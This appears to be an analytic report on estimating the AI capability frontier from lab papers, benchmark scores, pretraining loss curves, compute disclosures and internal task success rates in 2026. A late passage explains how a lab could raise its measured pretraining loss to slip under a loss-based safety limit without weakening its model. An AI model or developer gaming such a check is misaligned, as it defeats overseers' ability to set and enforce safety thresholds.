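OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on a construction from it. Even if each manuscript covered a different problem, removing all three would lower the 9.3% only to 9.2%. But the case shows that errors can spread when papers build on one another, and it happened before mathematicians had read most of the proofs. By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 papers, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Computer-checkable proofs in the language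 Lean accompanied 42% of the results, and checking these doesn't depend on how quickly mathematicians can read.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000. OpenAI tried 10.8 problems for each one on the list, so the cost per result would be about $1,100 to $11,000 if failures cost as much as successes. OpenAI hasn't published the cost of its failures. They may well have cost more, since ARC Prize found that o3's wrong answers tended to use more tokens than its correct ones.

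The average is also a poor guide to the hardest results. One of the most important shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros in part of the region where they might have been. OpenAI produced it outside its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues suspect that it took far more than three hours of computation. OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on computation for its earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

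### Three success rates that don't form a trend

Published success rates can't be compared if the problems differ. For example, OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research problems whose answers mathematicians had kept unpublished. OpenAI judged at least five of the attempts likely to be correct, after changing its mind about a sixth.

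| OpenAI's release | Problems tried | Problems solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026, First Proof | 10 | At least 5 | At least 50% |
| August 2026 | About 500, by rumour | 10 | About 2% |
| October 2026, full solutions | About 4,000 | About 234 | About 6% |
| October 2026, including partial progress | About 4,000 | 372 | 9.3% |

Neither the number of solutions nor the success rate is a sensible measure of OpenAI's progress. The number of solutions rose 37-fold between August and October. The success rate has fallen sharply since February, but the August problems had resisted mathematicians for a decade or more, whereas other mathematicians had already solved the First Proof problems. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI gave a 45% success rate in an earlier announcement, and the drop from 45% to 9.3% also can't be interpreted without knowing how the two sets of problems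 differed.

The amount of human help also varied. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* describes the First Proof attempt as a "chaotic sprint" in which staff broke the rules by prompting the model themselves. The five correct proofs are therefore partly the work of OpenAI's mathematicians. The Sociable reports that public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro, confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. This rare comparison of internal and public models on the same problems suggests that the internal model was stronger. But the public models didn't have a week of expert help, and a difference of three problems out of ten could easily be chance.

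When a lab doesn't report how many problems it tried, a fixed list that the lab didn't write can partly make up for the missing count. Leech and colleagues note that the October results cover 90 (18%) of 500 open problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics. OpenAI couldn't raise this percentage by trying more problems outside the list. But the figure includes partial results, and it is a single measurement because nobody has published an earlier model's score on the same 500 problems.

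Whether a low success rate matters depends on how easily someone can recognise a correct answer. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. A mathematician can use a proof checker to discard the failures, so the model may still be useful. A company that asks the same model for legal advice has no such checker and would mostly get bad advice. Record results in mathematics therefore can't support a forecast for work that people have to check by hand.

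### Publication is also a decision

A result becomes public only if the lab chooses to share it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and could hold "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months to avoid helping competitors. Such a policy would make results appear later on a chart of research, just as a longer release lag makes models appear later on a chart of products, and a paper that DeepMind never published would be missing from the chart.

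Labs also publish less than they used to about how they train their models. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023 withheld the model's size, training data and amount of computation, citing competition and safety. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere compile, scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose. Its average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers changed some of the questions and added new companies, so the real decline may have been smaller. When labs withhold training details, a forecaster can't tell whether a better result came from a better method or from more spending.

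OpenAI's October release was more open than its August one, but only in some respects. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) describes how mathematicians criticised the August papers for falling short of academic standards. Before October, OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians and then published statistics on its attempts. But it released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. It hasn't released the model, so outsiders can't repeat the runs.

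The same advisory group asked AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. OpenAI declined, but if it had agreed, a forecaster who relied on papers could have mistaken an ethical decision for a technical limit.

Papers can lag behind capability too. The web address of one of the withdrawn manuscripts contains the date 18 September, 18 days before OpenAI posted the collection. The model therefore had the ability by the posting date at the latest, and might have had it weeks or months earlier.

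### When a paper belongs on a trend line

A single verified success can show that a capability existed by a certain date. A correct Lean proof posted on 6 October 2026 shows that OpenAI had a system able to find it by then, even if the system failed on every other problem. To estimate reliability or cost, a forecaster also needs the failures and the budget. Estimating a rate of improvement requires at least two measurements of reliability or cost, made in the same way.

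Epoch AI has built a test that meets most of these requirements. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* explains that AI solutions to isolated open problems had been hard to interpret, because outsiders didn't know how significant the problems were or how hard people had tried to solve them. Epoch therefore collected problems that professional mathematicians had attempted without success. According to *About FrontierMath* (2026), each model gets four runs at every problem, with the same tools and up to a million tokens of output per run, and a mathematician confirms any solution before it counts towards the main chart.

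Epoch normally tests models around the time of their release, so the chart follows the public frontier. The test includes only problems whose solutions a program can check. Counterexamples are often easy to check this way, but they made up only 21% of OpenAI's October results. The test therefore probably leaves out much of what the newest models can do in mathematics.

A result from an unreleased model can go on a trend line if the evaluator used the same tasks and a similar budget as for the other points, and counted every failure. The line must then represent the capability frontier, and the model must be labelled as unreleased. The o3 preview's score of 75.7% comes close to this standard, because ARC Prize ran the test itself on private puzzles and recorded the tokens used. The 87.5% score doesn't belong on the same line, because it took 172 times as much computation. Similarly, ARC Prize's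 *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run and treats "preview" results as unofficial.

At the March 2025 price, however, even the six-attempt run would have cost about $20,000, so the preview's eligibility depended on which price ARC Prize assumed. A token limit would avoid this problem for versions of one model, but not for models of different sizes, because their tokens take different amounts of computation.

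OpenAI's October results could become the first point in a trend if someone ran later models on the same 4,000 problems with one prompt and a similar budget. OpenAI would have to disclose the full list, including the problems its model failed to solve. Later models may also learn the published proofs in training, so an evaluator would have to remove the solved problems. That would leave about 3,800, on which the October model's success rate was zero by construction. A new model that solved 5% of these would have improved on that rate, but the October model might have solved some of the same problems on a second attempt. To separate luck from progress, the evaluator would need to rerun the October model on the remaining problems, which only OpenAI can do.

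## Can labs' internal measurements replace public trend lines?

Labs can measure every model they train, whether or not they release it. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a record of such measurements, based mainly on pretraining loss, which shows how badly a base model predicts unseen text. A base model has been pretrained but has not had reinforcement learning or other post-training.

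Loss avoids many of the problems described so far, because prices, safeguards and product versions don't affect a base model. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce the loss, so reasoning effort has no influence either. An evaluator also doesn't have to wonder whether better prompts or tools would have improved the result.

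Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor. The better a model predicts a text, the less extra information someone needs to reconstruct that text from the model. He thinks progress in compression is key to understanding progress in AI, and proposes that labs use loss to compare models and set shared safety limits. Kaplan agrees that loss helps researchers forecast how strong a model will be, but objects to basing limits on it.

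### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 and an unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.732. Loss is an average of negative logarithms, so e^(−loss) gives the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigns to the correct next token. That mean rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4, 47% for Astra and 48% for the unreleased model.

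Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the released models' losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

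The earlier slope comes largely from the 0.08 fall in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Over the next two years, from GPT-4 to o3, loss fell by only 0.008. Mowshowitz observes that even GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had pretraining hardly better than GPT-4's, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. If the fit started with GPT-4, the earlier slope would be much closer to zero and the ratio much higher. A long plateau followed by a steep fall is therefore a more useful description than "seven times faster".

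### Would different dates remove the break?

METR fitted its trend using only released models and their release dates. This avoids the mixed dating conventions described earlier, but it also means that February 2026 is when the better base models began to reach customers. OpenAI must have finished pretraining them earlier.

If the time from the end of pretraining to release is the same for every model, dating models by the end of pretraining moves the break earlier without changing either slope. A four-month delay, for example, would put the break in October 2025. This delay is longer than the release lag because it also includes post-training.

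The ratio would change only if the delay had changed. If it shrank over the nine months from February to November 2026, the released models from those months would represent more than nine months of progress in pretraining:

corrected ratio = 7.1 / (1 + months by which the delay shrank / 9)

If the delay had shrunk by three months, the ratio would fall to 5.3, and if it had shrunk by six months, to 4.3. To explain the whole acceleration, the delay would have had to shrink by about 55 months, which is longer than the time between the releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The choice of dates therefore can't explain the break, though it could explain part of its size.

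The unreleased model's loss is 0.029 lower than Astra's. That is about ten weeks of progress at the new pace and about 16 months at the old pace. A forecaster can measure the lead precisely in loss and still be very unsure how much time it represents.

Some models may not have a clear end of pretraining. Vladimir Nesov argues in a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic probably keep pretraining existing base models and release improved versions as they go. Several points on a loss curve could then come from one long training run, and each would need the date of the version the lab used.

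### Did two years of work arrive at once?

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time to fix its problems, apply the accumulated research and scale up with its existing computing capacity. gw considers this the null hypothesis and thinks METR should have included it.

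Redating the models wouldn't test this explanation, which concerns a backlog of research ideas rather than finished models. Nobody gets an idea's full benefit until a lab trains a model with it. If gw is right, the capability frontier really did advance quickly in 2026, but the pace won't last.

In that case, an average over the plateau and the fall is a better basis for a forecast. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Astra in November 2026, loss fell by about 0.04 a year, roughly a quarter of the recent pace. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 around February 2027 at the recent pace, or around the end of that summer at the average pace.

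gw's account explains the shape of OpenAI's curve well, including the plateau. It can't explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, which METR noted after Anthropic published its own curve. But the change at Anthropic is less distinct, so much of the sevenfold figure may still be specific to OpenAI.

### A small test and a new tokenizer

The break could also come from the measurement. According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes it's possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

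A small test set makes every loss less precise, but all the models predict the same text, so an unusually hard passage raises the loss of all of them. This error is unlikely to produce a bend in early 2026. A greater concern is that the test consists entirely of one company's code. Raschka expects some future gains to come from decisions such as how much code to include in the training data. If OpenAI increased that share in 2026, loss on its code would fall more than loss on other text.

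The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, also affects the numbers. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, points out that two equally capable models can have different losses if their vocabularies differ in size. A larger vocabulary usually has longer tokens. The same text then contains fewer of them, and each is harder to predict, so the average loss per token goes up:

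total loss on a text = loss per token × number of tokens

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If the new tokenizer produces 5% fewer tokens from the same code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal 0.904 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86 on GPT-4's scale. The improvement over GPT-4 would be about 0.05, far more than the 0.006 on the chart.

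This change happened in 2024, so it can't have caused a break in 2026, but it could have hidden earlier progress and made the break look sharper. With the hypothetical 5%, the ratio between METR's two slopes would fall from about seven to about four. OpenAI could remove the problem by publishing loss per character, which doesn't depend on how a tokenizer divides the text.

### Equal losses and unequal abilities

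Anthropic replied in December 2026 with its own data. Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their AECI scores. 凤凰网 gives these values, in which the losses are comparable only within each company:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded ("3.6") | 0.279 | 132.9 |
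| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the AECI rose 22 points while loss hardly changed. The three Sonnet models gained 10.5 points with no noticeable change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems whose answers a program or another model can check, explains most of these differences. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. A base model might already solve a problem once in a hundred tries, because it assigns some probability to the right steps. After reinforcement learning, it may solve the problem on most tries, and it also learns to work through long problems and correct its mistakes. The lab measures the base model's loss before this training, so the measurement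 is the same for a weak chatbot and a strong reasoning model built on the same base.

Loss still contains information about ability. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both non-reasoning models, and GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and scores ten points higher. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan thinks loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A forecaster can therefore treat falling loss as evidence that stronger models are likely, but can't treat flat loss as evidence that progress has stopped.

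These figures also help explain why the public ECI accelerated in 2024. Epoch AI couldn't separate the possible causes, but OpenAI's loss data rule out better pretraining as a major cause at that company. This supports the first half of nostalgebraist's explanation, that OpenAI sped up in 2024 because of large-scale reinforcement learning.

The second half of the claim, that Anthropic sped up for the same reason about a year later, fits the loss data less well. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. It fell only slightly more over the previous two years, so pretraining probably contributed to Anthropic's later gains too. Some of the drop may reflect size, since Mythos Preview is probably a much larger model than the Sonnets.

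### METR's explanation for the missing break in capability scores

If base models suddenly improved much faster in early 2026, one might expect benchmark scores to show a break too. Neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index shows one at that time. Techkoll summarises an explanation that METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed on 5 December.

A model's score seems to depend on the quality of its base and on how efficiently it uses additional output tokens. Two models with equally good bases may score very differently if only one gives better answers when it writes longer ones. Both indices let models write long answers, so they measure the two factors together.

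OpenAI's history would fit this pattern. From 2024 to 2025, the base models barely changed while the reasoning models got much better at using long answers. In 2026, the base models improved rapidly. If the use of output tokens meanwhile improved more slowly, the total could have kept rising at a similar rate, with no break in either index.

METR says the note was less thoroughly reviewed than its research reports, and the idea is still a hypothesis. An evaluator could test it by giving OpenAI's models from 2024 to 2026 the same tasks with a small fixed limit on output. If the hypothesis is right, the scores should rise slowly until early 2026 and then more quickly. A steady rise would count against it and make a measurement problem in the loss data more likely.

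### Anthropic's unreleased models

Anthropic's curve begins with Claude 1, which had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023. Three unreleased models extend it beyond the public record:

| Model | Date in 凤凰网's account | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
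| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The August internal model had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. Anthropic therefore had a base model about as good as Fable 5.2's roughly three months before customers did. But the internal model's AECI was 3.6 points lower, so dating Fable 5.2's final score to August would overstate what Anthropic could do that month.

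The newest internal model scores 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2. That lead is worth nearly three months at Anthropic's recent pace, which METR estimates at about 29 points a year, and more than five months at Anthropic's old pace. In August, the internal model was only 1.2 points ahead of Fable 5.1. Three models over three months are too few to establish that the gap is growing, and one release could close most of it.

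Whether Anthropic's loss is falling faster than before depends on which models are compared. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, loss fell by about 0.02 a year. From Mythos Preview in April to the release of Fable 5.2 in November, it fell by 0.013, which is also about 0.02 a year. If the endpoint is instead the newest internal model, which has not been released, the rate is about 0.04 a year, which suggests that the pace has doubled.

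The rates also depend on the dates used. If we start from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview, the rate with the internal model falls from about 0.04 to 0.035. 凤凰网 dates Fable 5.2 to September, which may be a mistake or may be when it became available inside the company. Using that date raises the released models' rate to about 0.03. These calculations use only the first and last points, so they are rougher than METR's fit to OpenAI's data, but they show that moving a date by a few weeks can easily change a slope measured over half a year.

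The AECI comparison with OpenAI is also uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, three points below Fable 5.2, but Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the configuration available to the public. That difference could explain some of the three-point gap.

### Is training compute a better measure?

Before labs published their losses, outsiders often used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, to estimate the strength of unreleased models. Anthropic's December disclosures make this method look less reliable. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and often far fewer. He added that people often overestimate how much compute Anthropic's models need.

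Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, which has contributed more than compute to recent capability growth. He therefore considers total training compute a much worse guide to ability than loss. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any run exceeding 10^26 operations. Compute still matters for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, so a company with more chips may improve its methods faster even if its final training runs are small.

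The disclosure covers only "most" models, and Nesov thinks the Mythos and Fable models probably used more than 10^26 operations. These models matter most for a chart of record scores. backslashN reports a second clarification from McCandlish that the totals include reinforcement learning, so Anthropic didn't get below 10^26 simply by leaving out post-training.

Nesov's revision shows how uncertain outside estimates are. He had guessed that Anthropic initially trained the Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure, he halved his estimate of the hardware, from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000. These chips usually perform about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time, so an outsider who knew which chips a lab used and for how long, but not the numerical precision, could still be wrong by a factor of two.

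Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would help separate the effects of larger training runs from those of better methods. If the models since February lie on the old curve, OpenAI mainly used more compute, but if they lie below it, the company got more from each operation. Neither company has published compute figures for each model, so outsiders can't yet draw this chart.

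### Success rates on real research tasks

A lab can also record how often its agents complete the work its staff give them. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the share of research tasks its agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

These results come from tasks that somebody wanted done, including messy problems that are hard to turn into a benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses them and similar data from Google to argue that well-known forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He compares the companies' internal 80% time horizons with METR horizons that forecasters extrapolate from ECI scores. For the same models, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

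Naam also compares the companies' data with a reconstruction of the frontier on 1 September, which puts the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's ratio was only 33 in the first comparison, so much of the larger figure comes from the choice of model. The ratio of 33 is the better measure of how benchmarks differ from real work.

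Naam attributes this to benchmarks favouring tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. METR has found evidence of the same problem. Its research updates page, *Notes*, summarises a March 2026 study of code that AI agents wrote for a popular programming benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

But part of the gap could come from tasks that no agent could complete alone, an objection critics have raised to Naam's argument. An engineer might ask for something that requires a permission the agent lacks, or for an experiment that can't work. Suppose 15% of real tasks are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent would need to complete 94% of the possible ones. If success declines with task length as steeply as on METR's tests, the 94% horizon is about a fifth of the 80% horizon. Impossible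 tasks would then explain a fivefold gap, leaving a factor of about seven unexplained.

Using the 80% level also makes the gap between benchmarks and real work look larger. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of tasks lasting two to four hours, so their 50% horizon was probably a little over two hours, more than ten times the 80% horizon implied by Naam's figures. On METR's tests, the 50% horizon is only about five times the 80% horizon. At the 50% level, the gap would therefore be roughly half as large. Task length seems to affect success less in real work, perhaps because an unclear request can make even a short task fail.

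Naam's claim that improvement is much slower than forecast is less well supported. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. But from March to October, success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%. If success falls with task length as it does on METR's tests, horizons grew about 3.4-fold in those seven months, or doubled every four months. That is close to METR's own estimate of 129 days.

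Both findings can be right. The agents may have become better at long tasks while still making nearly as many mistakes on short ones, or most of the improvement may have come before June. The internal data are strong evidence that benchmark horizons overstate how much work a lab can hand to its agents, but much weaker evidence that the agents are improving slowly.

The tasks can also change from month to month. OpenAI reported success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models. If staff gave agents equal numbers of both tasks, the average would be 52%. If three-quarters of the tasks involved writing serving code, the average would fall to 38.5%, even though the agents were no worse. As staff learn to trust their agents, they may give them harder work, which would hide some of the agents' improvement. They may also stop assigning tasks that usually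 fail, which would exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI could correct for this by reporting results for a fixed mix of tasks alongside the raw average.

### Who decides what outsiders see?

Internal measurements remove many of the effects of release decisions, but the lab still decides whether to publish the measurements. OpenAI published its loss curve after nine months of unusually rapid improvement. A year earlier, the same chart would have shown almost no improvement in pretraining since GPT-4. If labs tend to disclose a measure when it looks impressive, forecasters will see too many accelerations and too few plateaus.

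Anthropic's openness has also varied. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its October assessment, then published its loss curve a month later. Mowshowitz quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who suspected, without inside information, that the unredacted assessment contained Anthropic's losses. If Calvin was right, outsiders learned about these losses in December only because Anthropic changed its mind. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon, and wants every lab to publish the kind of data OpenAI did.

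Each company also published its data to support a policy position. Pachocki argued for limits based on loss, and Kaplan argued that such limits would be inadequate on their own. Kaplan's examples are credible because the OpenAI losses come from OpenAI, but outsiders can't check the AECI scores.

Using loss as a limit could make it a worse measure. Kaplan points out that a lab could make its loss look higher with almost no harm to its business, because customers don't pay for low loss. For example, developers normally make smaller adjustments to the model's parameters towards the end of pretraining, and changing how they do this can raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model. A lab could lower its ECI only by making its product worse or lying about the results. A forecaster should therefore trust the existing loss curves more than any a lab publishes after a limit takes effect.

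A lab's decisions can change the internal curve itself. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. A flatter loss curve in early 2027 might reflect this delay rather than technical difficulty.

Outside auditors could make the internal record more reliable. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded evaluators, who would have access similar to an employee's and could test unreleased models directly. In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including these two, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month to carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. But an auditor who can check a lab's measurements may not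 be free to publish them, as METR's experience at Anthropic showed. Forecasters would also need the labs to agree in advance which results the auditor may release.

Some duties are legally binding, and METR's *Notes* lists a guide for lab staff to the relevant rules in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. According to 凤凰网, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 training operations as the main threshold to define a frontier model and impose safety obligations on its developer. If Anthropic's figures are right, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fall below that threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 since June. That would cover more models, but some frontier models could eventually fall below it too, because labs will need less compute to reach the same capability as algorithms improve.

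## How can a forecaster estimate the frontier from mixed data?

API models, open-weight models, papers, prices and internal measurements each miss a different part of the capability frontier. A forecaster who combines them must avoid mistaking a switch from one kind of data to another for progress. Six steps help, and a forecaster can try most of them on Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, which covers models up to May 2026.

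### Step 1: choose the target

A forecast can be about the best model anyone has trained, the best one outsiders can use, the best performance at a fixed cost per task, or the best open-weight model. Each target needs its own series. The table has a column for how outsiders can access each model, so a forecaster can filter the rows to separate some of these series.

| Target | Useful for forecasting | Best ECI score on 23 April 2026 |
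|---|---|---|
| Best trained model | How fast labs' own research will go | Unknown, but probably at least 159.35 |
| Best released model | What customers will be able to buy | 159.35 (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| Best at a fixed cost per task | Which work companies will automate | The ECI doesn't hold cost fixed |
| Best open-weight model | What anyone will be able to run and modify | 151.60 (Kimi K2.6) |

The table has a row for one unreleased system, Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, but no score for it.

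A line drawn from a model in one series to a model in another can be steeper than the trend in either series. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B scored 145.81 in July 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.22 nine months later, so a line between them rises by 16.7 points a year. Over almost the same period, OpenAI's models gained 11.6 points a year and the best open-weight models gained 7.9.

All the scores should also come from the same edition of the index. GPT-5 mini has 141.96 points in one edition and 145.59 in this one. The difference equals about three months of progress at the frontier's usual rate of 14 points a year.

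### Step 2: date every model by the same rule

The table has two dates for o3 because OpenAI announced the model on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. In this edition, o3 scores 147.27. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI announced and released on 23 April 2026, scores 158.22, which is 10.95 points higher.

| Date used for o3 | Days until GPT-5.5 | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 372 | 10.7 |
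| Announcement | 489 | 8.2 |

Two points can't establish a trend, only illustrate how sensitive a slope is to one date. But adding the four OpenAI models that set company records in between (GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4) changes little. A least-squares line through all six rises by 10.7 points a year if o3 is placed at its release date and by 8.2 if it is placed at its announcement, because the first point in a short series has a lot of influence on the slope.

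The ECI score is for the version of o3 released in April, so the lower figure also assumes that the different version announced in December was just as capable.

It is also safer to sort the table by each version's release date than by the "publication date" column, which mixes several kinds of event. For the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, that column lists 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI announced the original GPT-4o. For Kimi K2.5, it lists a date six days after the release.

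To estimate the capability of the best trained model, a forecaster needs internal dates, which are rarely known exactly. An interval reflects this uncertainty better than a single guessed date. METR (2026) dated its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, 47 days before Anthropic released the model on 9 November. A working version therefore existed by 23 September.

On METR's chart of Anthropic's models, dprkay found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 AECI points, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace, between versions that seem to share the same pretraining. A forecaster could date the early version of Mythos 5.2 to 23 September or before, place the final version between then and 9 November, and fit the trend once with each of those dates.

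### Step 3: fix the spending and the tools

A higher score can come from a better model, a larger budget or better tools. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of programming problems. They used a simple agent with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and limited each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The model solved about 33% of the problems. The best public agent known to use the same model solved 62.2%, so better scaffolding and a larger budget nearly doubled the score.

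The simplest remedy is to run every model with the same tools and the same budget. This makes the scores comparable, but it may understate what newer models can do, because they can often make better use of a large budget. A forecaster who can run more tests should measure each model at several budgets and compare the full curves of score against budget.

Suppose an old model solves 40% of a set of tasks at $1 each and 60% at $10, and a new one solves 50% at $1 and 75% at $10. The new model is better at both prices, by 10 and 15 percentage points. If its score rises by the same amount each time the budget doubles, it reaches 60% at about $2.50 per task, a quarter of what the old model cost for the same score. If the two models' curves of score against budget cross, as OpenAI's did when o1 beat o3 under a tight token limit, the forecaster has to name a budget before saying which model is better.

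This comparison isn't possible with the ECI table, which has only one score per model. The 10.7 points a year therefore include any gains from OpenAI letting its models use more computation per answer.

### Step 4: combine benchmarks and separate the labs

A trend measured on a single test can speed up or slow down because the test's tasks don't get harder at an even rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated METR's horizons for 26 models without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks hardly got harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extrapolated from models' progress through the easier range would overestimate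 the horizons of later models.

The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of people who succeeded at a task and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts, small samples and estimated times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about five months of growth at METR's current doubling time of 129 days.

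A forecast of the growth rate is therefore safer than a forecast of the date when horizons reach, say, one week. But the growth rate could also be wrong. ErnestScribbler changed only the human times, so the uneven difficulty that Fithian found remains. It was also impossible to test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could alter the doubling time.

An index of many benchmarks depends less on the quirks of any one test, though its scores still have wide intervals. In this edition, o3's interval runs from 144.19 to 154.26 and GPT-5.5's from 155.43 to 165.84. Subtracting opposite ends of the two intervals would give a gain of anywhere from 1 to 21 points a year. That range is probably far too wide, because some of the error affects all models together. Epoch AI sets GPT-5 at exactly 150 but still gives it an interval from 146.38 to 157.62, so part of each interval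 seems to reflect uncertainty about the whole scale. That part largely cancels out when a forecaster subtracts one score from another.

Fitting each lab separately removes another source of false trends. In a chart of the whole industry's records, the line may steepen because a lab with a short release lag has taken the lead from one with a long lag. Within one lab, the release policy is more likely to stay the same. The table gives these rates for three labs, calculated from the first and last model in each row and then extended to 23 April 2027:

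| Series | First model | Last model | Points a year | Score in April 2027 at this pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's main models | o3, 147.27 | GPT-5.5, 158.22 | 10.7 | 169.0 |
| Anthropic's Opus models | Opus 4, 143.37 | Opus 4.7, 156.18 | 14.2 | 170.7 |
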